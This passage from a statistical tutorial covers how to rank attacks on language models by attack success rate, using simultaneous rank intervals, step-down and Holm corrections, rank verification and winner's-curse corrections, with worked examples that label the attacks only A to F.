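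For the step-down version, Mogstad and colleagues split every pair into two one-sided hypotheses. For A and C, these are "A is no stronger than C" and "C is no stronger than A". Five attacks give twenty hypotheses, and the first pass rejects eight. Of the twelve that remain, four concern the undecided pairs, A with B and B with C. The other eight are the reverses of rejected hypotheses, such as "C is no stronger than A".

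An evaluator may be tempted to drop those eight because the scores point the other way, so no later pass will reject them. Simulating the critical value over only the two undecided pairs gives 2.21, which requires a lead of 0.088. A's lead of 0.10 would pass, and A would be first.

But dropping them breaks the proof that step-down testing is safe. The proof considers the first pass in which the procedure rejects a true hypothesis. Everything rejected in earlier passes was false, so the set used for the simulation still contains every true hypothesis. The maximum over that set is at least as large as the maximum over the true hypotheses alone. The critical value is therefore at least as large as the true hypotheses require, and the chance of wrongly rejecting any of them stays at 5% or less. If A is stronger than C, then "C is no stronger than A" is a true hypothesis. If the evaluator has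 dropped it, the simulation no longer covers all the true hypotheses, and the critical value may be too small.

Mogstad and colleagues cite Shaffer's 1980 result that removing both hypotheses of a pair does not, in general, control directional errors. Al Mohamad and colleagues likewise reject the usual step-down form of Tukey's test, because nobody has proved that it protects against wrong directions, "although some authors believe that it does". The step-down test's smaller critical value can support the claim that A and B differ in strength, but ranking them also requires knowing which is stronger.

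Keeping all twelve hypotheses gives a second critical value of about 2.56 and a required lead of 0.102. A's lead is still too small, so its rank interval stays at 1 to 2.

A symmetry argument confirms that A can't pass. In the simulation the errors are independent and equally large, so each of the twenty ordered pairs of attacks is equally likely to have the widest gap, from highest error to lowest. Twelve of those pairs remain, so the widest gap belongs to one of them in 60% of draws. The probability that the maximum over the twelve exceeds any given value is therefore at least 0.6 times the probability for all twenty. For the first probability to be 5%, the second can be at most 8.3%, which requires a critical value of at least 2.53, and A's lead is only 2.50 standard errors.

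Step-down testing can still change a result. With 161 successes, A would lead B by 0.105. This is below the 0.109 needed in the first pass but enough for the second, so A would rank first with simultaneous validity. The result also depends on the exact standard error. If A alone succeeded on 40 prompts and B alone on 20, the standard error would be 0.038 and A's recorded lead would be 2.63 standard errors, just above the 2.56 threshold.

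The gain is usually modest. Al Mohamad and colleagues built a sequential version of their method that also keeps the reversed hypotheses, and applied it to about 60 Dutch hospitals, compared by the type of surgery each hospital chose. It shortened five intervals by one rank each.

### Other ways to build the intervals

Al Mohamad and colleagues start from Tukey's honest significant difference test (1953), which compares all pairs of averages. Like the third step above, it bases its critical value on the largest standardized difference under normal errors, so it also gives 2.73 in the five-attack example. Their version assumes that the scores have independent errors. Mogstad and colleagues' simulation doesn't require that assumption, so it is the better choice for attacks tested on shared prompts.

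Another approach first computes simultaneous intervals for the five scores, then calls two attacks different only if their intervals don't overlap. With independent standard errors of 0.028, each interval must extend 2.57 standard errors on each side, so two attacks must differ by more than 0.145. A leads C by only 0.14, so the top three attacks all get rank intervals of 1 to 3, and the evaluator can no longer conclude that A is in the top two. Mogstad and colleagues attribute this loss to computing intervals for the scores first. Ranks depend only on the differences between scores, and intervals wide enough to cover the scores themselves are wider than those comparisons require.

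| Method | Lead required | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous intervals for the scores | 0.145 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Bonferroni, ten pairs | 0.112 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| All pairs, one pass | 0.109 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| All pairs, second pass of step-down | 0.102 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| A alone, named in advance | 0.098 | 1 | – | – |

D is fourth and E fifth under every method that ranks them.

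Bonferroni's correction gives a critical value of 2.81 here, close to the simulated value of 2.73. The gap widens slowly with more attacks, and for ten the values are 3.26 and 3.16. The simulated values are lower because the simulation, unlike Bonferroni's correction, accounts for the overlap between comparisons that share an attack.

Holm's correction is the step-down form of Bonferroni's. The evaluator sorts the p-values of m hypotheses, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The correction works directly on p-values and is valid however the tests depend on one another, so an evaluator can use it with exact versions of McNemar's test and avoid the normal approximation.

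*csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes a method of this kind for opinion polls. To compare two parties, it takes only the respondents who chose one or the other and tests whether their split could come from a fair coin. It then applies Holm's correction to the one-sided p-values of all ordered pairs and counts rejections to get ranks. McNemar's test has the same form for two attacks, using only the prompts on which exactly one of them succeeded. The poll formula doesn't fit attack data, because each respondent picks one party, whereas several attacks can succeed on the same prompt. The evaluator has to compute the paired p-values separately and then apply the same correction and counting.

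In the five-attack example, when A alone succeeded on 40 prompts and B alone on 20, the one-sided p-value for A over B is 0.0067. The eight clear pairs all have p-values below 0.001 and pass. Twelve hypotheses then remain, so the next threshold is 0.05/12 = 0.0042. The p-value for A over B is above it, and A's rank interval stays at 1 to 2. An evaluator who ran Holm's correction on the ten two-sided tests would compare the two-sided p-value of 0.013 with 0.05/2 = 0.025 and declare A first. This is another form of the mistake of dropping the reversed hypotheses.

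The exact tests and the normal approximation disagree on this split, because the second pass of the simulated method narrowly put A first. The exact result is safer to report.

Al Mohamad and colleagues point to another error in published hospital comparisons. Some analysts applied Holm's correction separately to each hospital, covering only that hospital's comparisons with the others. With five attacks, this would mean five separate corrections, each covering four comparisons. The resulting ranges are marginal, so the analyst can't claim with the stated confidence that all five hold at once.

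With the partitioning principle, the evaluator instead tests every possible order of the attacks, with ties allowed, as a hypothesis at the 5% level. Each attack's interval then spans all the ranks it holds in the orders that are not rejected. Exactly one order is true, so the evaluator doesn't need to correct for multiple testing. The test keeps the true order with at least 95% probability, and when it does, every interval contains its attack's true rank. Five attacks have 541 possible orders and ten have more than 102 million, so testing them one by one soon becomes impractical. Mogstad and colleagues mention another advantage of comparing pairs, which is that it shows which rivals lie above and below each attack as well as how many there are.

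One popular method is to resample the data, or simulate new scores around the observed ones, rank the attacks each time and report the range that contains most of each attack's simulated ranks. This method fails because it treats the observed scores as if they were the true ones. An attack that came last through bad luck will rarely reach the top in the simulations, even if it is the strongest.

Al Mohamad and colleagues tested a version that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2014 for simultaneous intervals. They simulated ten institutions whose scores each had a standard error of 1, and counted how often all ten intervals contained the true ranks, which should happen 95% of the time. The method was least reliable when the true scores were close together, which is also when the ranking is most uncertain. All ten intervals were correct 37% of the time when the true scores spanned only 0.1,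 54% for a span of 1, 84% for a span of 7 and 90% for a span of 15.

### When the normal approximation fails

The simulated critical value relies on the differences having roughly normal errors and on the data giving good estimates of their standard errors. Both assumptions can fail when two attacks give different results on only a few prompts, even in a large evaluation.

Suppose two of five attacks have different outcomes on only 8 of 60 prompts, and the same attack succeeds on all eight. Its lead is 0.133 and the estimated standard error is 0.044, so the lead is 3.04 standard errors, above the critical value of 2.73. The exact one-sided p-value is the probability of eight heads in eight fair coin tosses. This is 0.0039, above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025 for the twenty ordered pairs. The normal method therefore separates the two attacks when the exact method would not.

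The same problem is worse when success rates are near 0 or 1. If an attack fails on every prompt, the simulation treats its true score as known to be exactly zero, as the usual interval does. If two attacks have identical marks on every prompt, the standard error of their difference is zero, so the standardized difference is undefined.

Clustered prompts also leave fewer observations for estimating the covariance matrix. If 200 prompts consist of 20 requests in ten wordings each, only 20 request averages remain, far too few to estimate the 435 covariances among 30 attacks.

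Exact tests assume independent prompts and need a single success-or-failure mark for each one, so they can't handle graded scores or averages over repeated responses. They are also conservative, as earlier simulations of McNemar's test showed, which makes the rank intervals conservative too. When marks are binary and a rank depends on a pair with few disagreements, an evaluator can run both methods and report the exact result if they differ. For graded scores, the main remedy is to use more prompts.

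### The csranks package and the PISA league table

Chetverikov and colleagues wrote csranks, a free R package that implements Mogstad and colleagues' method. The user supplies the scores and their covariance matrix, and chooses marginal or simultaneous intervals. Chetverikov and colleagues illustrate the package with the 2018 PISA mathematics test in 37 OECD countries.

The United Kingdom was 13th. Its marginal interval runs from 7 to 23, so even a researcher interested only in that country could not confidently say which half of the table it was in. The simultaneous interval for Germany runs from 7 to 24. Many countries in the middle of the table have similar scores, so a small error moves a country past several neighbours. Ranks at the bottom are much more certain. Colombia's 95% interval contains only rank 37, and the intervals for Mexico and Chile contain two ranks each.

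The same method can produce almost no ranking. Mogstad and colleagues ranked the 50 most populous US commuting zones, areas within which people travel to work, by how well children from poorer families did as adults. On one measure, with small standard errors, San Francisco came first with a simultaneous interval of 1 to 4. On a second measure, which used only families who had moved and had much larger errors, Seattle came first with an interval of 1 to 44. For the Dutch hospitals, Al Mohamad and colleagues found that intervals based on deaths within 30 days covered the whole range of ranks. The hospitals could have been equally good, or the data could have been too weak to separate them. An attack comparison with few prompts can end the same way, and the evaluator should then publish the wide intervals and not name a leader.

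The number of simulated draws in csranks matters when ranking attacks. *Confidence sets for ranks*, the package's documentation, lists 1,000 draws and the step-down version as the defaults. A critical value estimated from 1,000 draws has a simulation error of about 0.05. In the five-attack example, the second-pass critical value of 2.56 is 0.06 above A's standardized lead, so about one run in ten would place A first because of simulation error alone. With 100,000 draws, the error falls to about 0.005.

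The other setting is the covariance matrix. The PISA illustration sets every covariance to zero, on the assumption that the countries' scores have independent errors. An evaluator who did the same for attacks on shared prompts would lose the precision gained from pairing. For A and B, the standard error of the difference would be 0.043 instead of 0.04, so A's lead would be 2.3 standard errors. A would then fail to reach first place even if the evaluator had named it in advance. The right input is the covariance matrix of the prompt-by-attack table divided by the number of prompts.

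## Testing only which attacks hold the top places

A developer who plans to repair the weakness behind the strongest attack may not care whether D is stronger than E. The simultaneous rank intervals still guard against errors in that comparison, which raises the lead required to separate every pair, including A and B. An evaluator who asks only about the top can test fewer claims and so accept a smaller lead. In the five-attack example, A's lead is then large enough to put it first.

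### Multiple comparisons with the best

The oldest method of this kind, multiple comparisons with the best, compares each attack with the best of the others and keeps it in the confidence set for the best attack unless it scores significantly lower. *Rank Verification for Exponential Families* (Hung and Fithian, 2016) traces the method to papers by Edwards and Hsu in 1983 and Hsu in 1984. *The Leaderboard Lottery* adapts it to language-model leaderboards with a bootstrap that resamples shared prompts.

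The method needs a smaller critical value because only one mistake counts, which is dropping the truly strongest attack. Call that attack M. The evaluator doesn't know which attack M is, but its identity doesn't depend on the data. No rival is truly stronger than M, so a rival can only lead M by a wide margin through chance. The critical value therefore has to cover the largest of

(Z(k) − Z(M))/SE(k, M)

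over the four rivals k, where Z is again the simulated error of a score. That is four differences in one direction, while the full ranking covers ten differences in both directions. For five equally precise scores with independent errors, the critical value is about 2.16, whichever attack M happens to be.

The margin is then 2.16 × 0.04 = 0.086. B is 0.10 below A, and C, D and E are further behind, so the set contains only A. If A had scored 0.74, B and C would have been within the margin and the set would have been A, B and C.

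When the scores differ in precision, the evaluator tests each attack in turn as if it were M. The evaluator simulates a critical value for that attack and drops the attack if any rival leads it by more than that value. The 95% guarantee still holds because only the test of the real M can cause a mistake.

### Why the rank interval still allowed A to be second

The simultaneous interval for A ran from 1 to 2 because A's lead of 0.10 was below the 0.109 that the single-step method required. The new result is consistent with that interval, which includes first place. The 95% confidence of the simultaneous intervals applies to all five ranges together, while multiple comparisons with the best applies it only to the claim that no attack is stronger than A and doesn't rank the others.

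The margin is even smaller than the 0.098 required when the evaluator named A in advance, because that calculation had to guard against errors in both directions.

Adding "A is first" to the published rank intervals can lower confidence in the whole report from 95% to 90%, because each procedure has up to a 5% chance of a mistake. Running both procedures at 97.5% keeps the overall confidence at 95%. The margin for first place then becomes about 0.098, and the lead required in the full ranking becomes about 0.119. A still comes first, though narrowly, and the other four rank intervals stay the same. The evaluator has to decide how to split the 5% error allowance between the two procedures before seeing the scores.

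### Testing the winner against the runner-up

Rank verification tests a slightly stronger claim, that the winner is truly stronger than every other attack. The evaluator runs an ordinary two-sided test of the winner against the runner-up at the 5% level, with no correction for the number of attacks. A leads B by 2.5 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.012, so A passes. The required lead is only 1.96 × 0.04 = 0.078.

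Hung and Fithian's example is a 2016 poll of 890 Iowa Republicans, in which Donald Trump had 276 supporters and Ted Cruz 214. If the two were equally popular, a split at least this uneven among their 490 supporters would have a probability of 0.006. The test leaves out everyone who chose another candidate, but it still verifies that Trump led every other candidate.

Hung and Fithian prove that the test is valid when the scores are equally precise and independent, and in some other cases, such as polls, even though the data picked both of the attacks being compared. A false claim requires an attack other than the strongest to come top and then pass the test. Only one attack comes top in any evaluation, so if each weaker attack passes at most 5% of the time when it comes top, the overall rate of false claims is at most 5%.

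If B comes top although A is at least as strong, B can be wrongly declared the strongest only if it wrongly passes its test against A. The evaluator could therefore require B to pass a test against every rival without correcting for the number of tests, as with a winner predicted in advance.

Choosing B because it came top requires a correction, since its lead over A must then be positive. If the two attacks are equally strong, a positive lead exceeds 1.64 standard errors 10% of the time, double the intended rate for a one-sided test. Using a two-sided test removes exactly this excess. When all the scores are equally precise, the comparison with the runner-up always gives the largest p-value, so an evaluator who has tested the runner-up can skip the other rivals.

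The critical value stays at 1.96 however many attacks the evaluator compares. The other two columns below assume equally precise scores with independent errors.

| Attacks | Multiple comparisons with the best | Winner against runner-up | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.64 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 1.92 | 1.96 | 2.34 |
| 5 | 2.16 | 1.96 | 2.73 |
| 10 | 2.42 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| 20 | 2.63 | 1.96 | 3.54 |

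With two or three attacks, multiple comparisons with the best needs a smaller lead than rank verification because it allows A to be tied for first, while rank verification rules out a tie. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) makes the same distinction for two equally precise scores, where an uncorrected one-sided test is enough to claim that the winner is at least as strong as the other.

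The same test gives a lower limit for the winner's lead. The ordinary 95% interval for A minus B starts at 0.10 − 0.078 = 0.022, so the evaluator can claim that A is at least 2.2 percentage points stronger than every other attack.

The evaluator can then continue down the order, testing second against third, third against fourth, and so on, until a test fails. Hung and Fithian prove that the chance of any false claim in the whole sequence is still at most 5%. In the poll, this procedure verified the first four places. In the five-attack example, it stops after A because B leads C by only one standard error.

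### When the scores differ in precision

With unequal variances, the runner-up may no longer be the hardest rival to rule out. *Gaussian Rank Verification* (Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker, 2025) constructs an extreme case with five normal variables. Four have similar means and very small variances. The fifth has a slightly higher mean and a very large variance, so it often falls below several of the others by chance. When it does, the winner and runner-up both have very small variances, so even a tiny gap between them looks decisive. In the draw the paper illustrates, the test verifies the wrong winner with a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁹.

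Goldwasser and colleagues calculate that at a nominal 5% the test makes a false claim at least 34.4% of the time in this setting. (Their calculation uses the one-sided threshold of 1.64. The two-sided threshold of 1.96 would give a somewhat lower figure.)

Attack success rates (ASRs) near 0 or 1 have smaller variances. With 200 prompts, the standard error is 0.010 at an ASR of 0.98 and 0.035 at an ASR of 0.50. But this alone doesn't reproduce the failure, because in the constructed case the imprecise variable is also the best one. An attack that is truly stronger than one with a 98% success rate must succeed even more often, so its score is precise too. Under Hung and Fithian's theorem, testing the winner against the runner-up with Fisher's exact test is valid whatever the success rates, if the attacks run on separate sets of prompts of equal size.

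The danger is greater when precision differs for another reason, such as cost. Suppose a sixth attack, F, is so expensive that the evaluator runs it on only 20 prompts, and it succeeds on 13. Its ASR is 0.65, with a standard error of 0.107, which puts it in fourth place, 0.15 behind A. That gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, and A's clear lead over B is not evidence that A is stronger than F.

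Shared prompts can have a similar effect even when all attacks run on the same number of them. If B succeeds on nearly the same prompts as A, the difference between their success rates has a small standard error. C may have a lower success rate than B and still be harder to separate from A, because the results of A and C differ on many more prompts.

Goldwasser and colleagues repair the test for independent scores by comparing the winner with every rival j, using the p-value

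p(j) = P(Z > D(j)) / P(Z > t(j)),

where Z is a standard normal variable and D(j) is the winner's lead over j in standard errors. The denominator corrects for selection. It uses t(j), the smallest lead over j with which the winner would still have come top, given the scores of the other rivals. For the runner-up, t is zero and the denominator is ½, which doubles the one-sided p-value and gives the two-sided test again. The evaluator accepts the winner only if the largest of these p-values is below 0.05. In the constructed case the largest is 0.42, from the comparison with the imprecise variable, so the false claim disappears.

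They also applied the test to a US health survey that divided respondents into five education groups of about 450 to 2,270 people. College graduates slept longest, 0.15 hours a night more than the runner-up, the smallest group. The p-value was 0.055, so they couldn't verify at the 5% level that graduates sleep longest.

### Verifying the top k as a group

An evaluator may want to know which three attacks are strongest without caring about their order. *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure* (Sood, 2025) gives a test for this that also handles unequal variances and correlated scores. The evaluator takes the k highest-scoring attacks and pairs each one with every attack outside the group. For each pair, the evaluator divides the difference in score by its standard error. If the smallest of these values exceeds 1.96, the group is verified as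 the true top k.

For k = 1, this means testing the winner against the attack that is the fewest standard errors behind it, which may not be the runner-up. This test would have caught attack F.

In the five-attack example, all differences have the same standard error, so the closest pair is always the last attack inside the group and the first one outside it.

| Group | Closest pair | Lead in standard errors | Verified |
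|---|---|---|---|
| Top one: A | A and B | 2.5 | yes |
| Top two: A, B | B and C | 1.0 | no |
| Top three: A, B, C | C and D | 4.0 | yes |

The test for the top three compares six pairs of attacks, but again it needs no correction for the number of pairs. If the group is wrong, at least one of those pairs would have to pass its own test by chance.

This simple rule is a safe shortcut for a fuller test that Sood derives. The two are identical when the scores are independent, or when they have equal variances and every pair has the same correlation. With other patterns of correlation, the shortcut can be much less likely to verify the winner. In a deliberately unfavourable simulation at the 10% level, the full test verified the winner every time and the shortcut less than 6% of the time. Both assume normal errors and a known covariance matrix. In practice, an evaluator has to estimate that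 matrix from the prompts, so attacks that disagree on only a few prompts cause the same problem here as for rank intervals.

Sood argues that with more than two attacks, the test makes simultaneous methods inadmissible for this question, meaning that it is never worse than they are and sometimes better. It separates the top k from the rest whenever the all-pairs method does, and it verifies some groups that the all-pairs method can't, with the same 5% limit on false claims. For independent scores, the all-pairs critical value keeps growing with the number of attacks, at least in proportion to the square root of that number's logarithm. Sood shows that the new test also outperforms a sharper simultaneous method designed for the top places, based on the work of Hsu and of Bofinger.

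The argument is convincing for an evaluator who wants a yes or no about one group, but a failed test leaves that evaluator with nothing to report. The test of the top two fails, and that result alone doesn't show that E is outside the top two. The simultaneous rank intervals show that E is outside and A is inside.

### Three claims that sound alike

Reports on attack comparisons can easily confuse three claims about the top k:

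- This attack is in the top k.
- These attacks are exactly the top k.
- This set contains all of the top k.

The first claim is about a single attack and does not specify which attacks hold the other places. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) certify this claim from simultaneous rank intervals, using the same rule that placed A in the top two. They also certify that an attack is outside the top k if the lower limit of its interval is above k. Sood's test verifies the second claim instead.

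The third claim allows extra attacks in the set, so an evaluator can always make it, although the set may be large. In the csranks package, Chetverikov and colleagues build such a set by computing simultaneous lower limits on the ranks and keeping every attack whose lower limit is at most k. *Inference for Ranks*, the paper behind the package, has a more direct method that gave smaller sets in simulations, but it takes more computation and csranks doesn't include it. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) reports an inner and an outer top-k set for language models, which correspond to the first and third claims. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) likewise has one test for placing a named item in the top k and a separate procedure for screening out items that can't belong there.

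The three claims give different answers in the five-attack example.

| Claim, with method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the top k (simultaneous rank intervals) | none | A | A, B, C |
| Exactly the top k (Sood's test) | A | not verified | A, B, C |
| Contains all of the top k (simultaneous lower limits) | A, B | A, B, C | A, B, C |

A developer who wants to repair the weaknesses behind the two strongest attacks needs the third claim, and should work on A, B and C. Working only on the attacks certified to be in the top two would cover A but miss the other top-two attack.

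For k = 1, the csranks set contains A and B, while multiple comparisons with the best left only A. Part of the difference comes from ties. The csranks set must include every attack tied for first, but multiple comparisons with the best only limits the chance of dropping each tied attack separately. If all five attacks were equally strong, the second method would drop any particular one at most 5% of the time, but at least one of them in about 20% of evaluations.

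### Choosing the question before seeing the scores

Those who prefer full rank intervals reply that an evaluator gets these gains only by fixing the question in advance. The five-attack example shows why an evaluator might be tempted to choose it afterwards. A's lead of 0.10 falls just short of the 0.102 that step-down testing requires, but it exceeds the 0.086 required by multiple comparisons with the best and the 0.078 required by rank verification. An evaluator who computes the rank intervals first, finds that A could be second, and then switches to a method that puts A first can no longer claim 95% confidence.

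Choosing k after seeing the results is just as risky, so Goldwasser and colleagues state their top-k test for a predetermined k. Suppose ten attacks form five tied pairs, with wide gaps between the pairs and independent errors. If the evaluator tests the top k for every k from 1 to 9 and reports every group that passes, five of the nine tests split a tied pair. Each of those five has a 5% chance of passing wrongly, so the chance of at least one false claim is about 23%. The downward sequence from Hung and Fithian avoids this by stopping at the first failure, but in the five-attack example it would stop before reaching the clear gap between C and D.

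Simultaneous rank intervals let the evaluator choose k after seeing the results, because Sargent and colleagues derive the top-k certificates for every k from one set of intervals for the differences. This is the main argument for a full ranking, and it is strong when the comparison is exploratory. It matters much less to a developer who wrote down before the run that only first place would affect the decision.

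An evaluator who can't choose k in advance can also split the prompts. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) uses pilot data to pick a candidate group, then tests only the comparisons between that group and the rest on new data. For the top two of five attacks, that is six comparisons instead of ten. The evaluator can't then pick a different group and test it on the same new data.

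Because the new prompts were not used to choose the group, one-sided tests with a critical value of 1.64 are enough. But if the pilot uses 100 of the 200 prompts, leaving 100 for the tests, the standard error of each difference rises from 0.04 to 0.057. The required lead is then 0.093, whereas an evaluator who chose k beforehand and ran a two-sided test on all 200 prompts would need a lead of 0.078.

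## Correcting the estimated strength of the top attack

A test can put A first whether A's true score is 0.05 or 0.95. A developer would treat those two results very differently, so it matters how often A succeeds as well as where it ranks. Using the top attack's recorded score as the estimate gives a value that is too high on average, because of the winner's curse. Statisticians have several corrections for this, which can give very different intervals for the same data.

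Ten attacks tested on 100 prompts might score 0.58, 0.56, 0.55, 0.53, 0.51, 0.49, 0.47, 0.45, 0.44 and 0.42. Each score has a standard error of about 0.05, so the usual 95% interval for the top attack, which does not correct for the winner's curse, runs from 0.48 to 0.68.

The simplest fix is projection, in which the evaluator computes simultaneous intervals for all the attacks and reports the winner's. With Bonferroni's correction, each interval extends 2.81 standard errors on either side, so the winner's interval runs from 0.44 to 0.72. It is valid however the errors are correlated. But it is still centred on the inflated score, and it would be just as wide if the runner-up had scored 0.16, even though luck could hardly have decided the winner in that case.

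### The conditional method

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) corrects the score by considering only the evaluations in which the same attack wins. Given that the runner-up scored 0.56, the top attack wins only if it scores above 0.56. If the errors are independent, its score therefore follows a normal distribution with the part below 0.56, the truncation point, removed.

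If the winner's true score is μ, the probability that it scores at least 0.58, given that it beat 0.56, is

P(Z > (0.58 − μ)/0.05) / P(Z > (0.56 − μ)/0.05),

where Z is a standard normal variable. This probability rises with μ. The corrected estimate is the μ at which it equals one half, which is 0.507. The ends of the 95% interval are the values at which it equals 2.5% and 97.5%, and these are 0.11 and 0.67.

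The estimate is median-unbiased, meaning it is as likely to be too high as too low. The more familiar kind of unbiased estimate has an average error of zero, but selection can make such an estimate impossible. *Bayesian methods to overcome the winner's curse in genetic studies* (2009) proves that none exists for results that had to pass a significance threshold, and cites a similar proof for a treatment chosen because it beat another.

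The lower end of 0.11 looks far too low for an attack that succeeded on 58 of 100 prompts, but the method takes the win as given, however improbable it was. An attack with a true score of 0.30 would beat 0.56 only about once in ten million evaluations. In those rare cases, though, it would reach 0.58 about 11% of the time, so a score of 0.58 isn't strong evidence against 0.30. When a winner finishes just above the truncation point, many low true scores fit the result almost equally well. Andrews and colleagues cite a proof that these intervals have infinite expected length.

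The problem nearly disappears when the winner is clear. If the runner-up had scored 0.48, two standard errors behind, the corrected estimate would be 0.578 with an interval of 0.46 to 0.68, close to the usual interval.

Shared prompts also help, because they correlate the errors in the attacks' scores. The 2019 version of *Inference on Winners*, by Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, gives the truncation point for correlated scores. If all scores have the same standard error and every pair of errors has correlation r, the truncation point is the winner's score minus its lead divided by 1 − r. With r = 0.5, the lead of 0.02 is doubled to 0.04 and the truncation point falls to 0.54. The estimate rises to 0.555 and the interval narrows to 0.34–0.68. An evaluator who ignored the correlation would correct the score too much.

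### The hybrid method

The hybrid method rules out implausible values before it conditions on the attack having ranked first. In the ten-attack example, with independent errors, it has two steps.

1. Compute a simultaneous interval at the 99.5% level. It extends 3.48 standard errors on either side of 0.58, from 0.406 to 0.754.
2. Repeat the conditional calculation on the assumption that the true score lies in that interval, and use the remaining 4.5% of the error allowance for the two ends.

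The hybrid interval runs from 0.41 to 0.67, with an estimate of 0.508. It can never be longer than the simultaneous interval from the first step, which is why its lower end stops near 0.406. The estimate is no longer exactly median-unbiased, but the chance that it is too high stays within 0.25 percentage points of 50%.

The table compares the methods for the ten attacks and for attack A in the five-attack example, again with independent errors. The last row shows the zoom correction, which the next part explains.

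| Method | Ten attacks: top 0.58, next 0.56 | Five attacks: A 0.80, B 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual interval | 0.48 to 0.68 | 0.745 to 0.855 |
| Projection, Bonferroni | 0.44 to 0.72 | 0.727 to 0.873 |
| Conditional | 0.11 to 0.67 | 0.744 to 0.855 |
| Hybrid | 0.41 to 0.67 | 0.743 to 0.856 |
| Zoom correction, simple version | 0.44 to 0.72 | 0.731 to 0.869 |

A leads B by 3.5 times the standard error of a single score, so the conditional and hybrid methods barely change A's interval. Projection still widens it by about a third.

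The same contrast appears in a job-training experiment that Andrews and colleagues reanalysed. One of 13 sites raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, but when 12 other sites tried to copy its programme, the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135. In simulations based on the experiment, the winning site's estimate was too high almost 90% of the time, but the actual winner was so far ahead that the corrections changed its estimate by at most $3. Andrews and colleagues had to reconstruct the standard errors, which the original report omitted. Their corrected forecasts for the second study contained only positive effects, so they concluded that the winner's curse alone could not explain the failure. An evaluator whose top attack does badly in a later test can use the same calculation to check whether luck in the first test is enough to explain the result.

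The methods differ greatly when competitors are close. Andrews and colleagues also selected the neighbourhoods with the best estimated prospects for children in 50 US commuting zones. The usual intervals were 1.13 percentile points wide on average, the hybrid ones 3.58 and the conditional ones 21.46. The average estimated gain from living in the selected neighbourhoods fell from 12.25 points to 10.27 with the hybrid correction and to 8.19 with the conditional one.

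The longer conditional intervals provide a stronger guarantee. For each attack, they contain the true score in 95% of the evaluations it wins. The hybrid method guarantees 95% only across all evaluations, whichever attack wins. If a weak attack wins through extreme luck, its hybrid interval will probably miss its true score, but such wins are too rare to pull the overall rate below 95%.

*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that the guarantee needed depends on the question. A claim about drug A, made because A won a trial, needs the conditional guarantee, while a claim about whichever treatment won may need only the overall one. An evaluator who reports the top score for every new model, whichever attack obtained it, is making the second kind of claim. The interval from 0.11 to 0.67 illustrates why Andrews and colleagues recommend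 the hybrid method unless there is a specific need for conditional coverage.

### The zoom correction

Projection protects against errors in all ten scores, including those of attacks too weak to have ranked first. Zrnic and Fithian's zoom correction concentrates that protection on the contenders for first place.

The method starts by testing proposed sets of true scores. The test rejects a set if any observed score differs from its proposed true score by more than r or half the attack's gap to the best proposed score, whichever is larger. This allowance is so wide for weak attacks that they almost never cause a rejection. The test can therefore use a smaller r for the contenders and still reject the correct set at most 5% of the time. The evaluator keeps every set that passes and reports the range of the winner's true scores across those sets.

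A simple version amounts to a Bonferroni correction over the contenders alone. Suppose ten attacks each ran on 2,500 prompts, giving each score a standard error of about 0.01. If three attacks scored close to 0.58 and seven close to 0.40, the winner's interval would extend 2.39 standard errors on either side, as if there had been only three attacks. If the other nine attacks were all far behind the winner, the interval would extend 1.96 standard errors, the same as the usual interval.

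In the ten-attack example with 100 prompts, the correction gives the same result as Bonferroni's. Zrnic and Fithian show that this happens whenever the Bonferroni intervals of the highest and lowest attacks overlap. Here they do overlap, since the highest attack's interval runs from 0.44 to 0.72 and the lowest's from 0.28 to 0.56.

The main advantage of the zoom correction is that it needs weaker assumptions than the conditional and hybrid methods, which require normal errors and a good estimate of the covariance matrix. It needs only a bound on how often each score is off by a given amount, and it allows any correlation between attacks. The simple version's interval is valid for the true score of the winning attack and for that of the strongest attack, even if these are different attacks. An evaluator might compare the top score with either value.

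Zrnic and Fithian tested the methods at the 90% level in simulations with 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates. The conditional intervals were often very wide, while the zoom and hybrid intervals were generally similar in width. The hybrid method did relatively worse with many candidates, because its first step still allows for errors in all of them. When the normal approximation is good and the covariance is known, they think the hybrid method is typically the most precise, and they suggest using the zoom correction for its first step.

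They also applied the correction to Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two language models' answers. The confidence set for the model with the best true win rate contained six models, compared with nine under the full simultaneous correction. With a different measure of strength, it contained one model, compared with two under the full correction.

### Several winners at once

A developer who wants to know how strong the top three attacks are needs three intervals that hold at once. Zrnic and Fithian extend the zoom correction to the top k attacks by measuring each attack's gap from k-th place instead of from first. For A, B and C in the five-attack example, each interval extends 0.072 on either side of the estimate. This is barely less than the 0.073 from Bonferroni's correction, because D and E are too close to third place to be left out of the correction.

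Petrou-Zeniou and Shaikh (2024), in *Inference on Multiple Winners with Applications to Economic Mobility*, propose a different, two-step method. The evaluator first computes simultaneous limits for all the differences between true scores, to identify the attacks that could plausibly have reached the chosen places. The evaluator then finds the critical value by simulating the errors of those attacks under the least favourable differences that the limits allow. Part of the 5% error allowance is reserved for the first step. In their simulations, the intervals were up to 27% shorter than those from projection and up to 11% shorter than those from an earlier method by Zrnic and Fithian.

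The hybrid method has no practical extension that covers several winners jointly, but it does extend to a single attack at another rank, such as third. Andrews, Bowen and colleagues (2023) work out that case, and their Multiple Inference package does the calculations.

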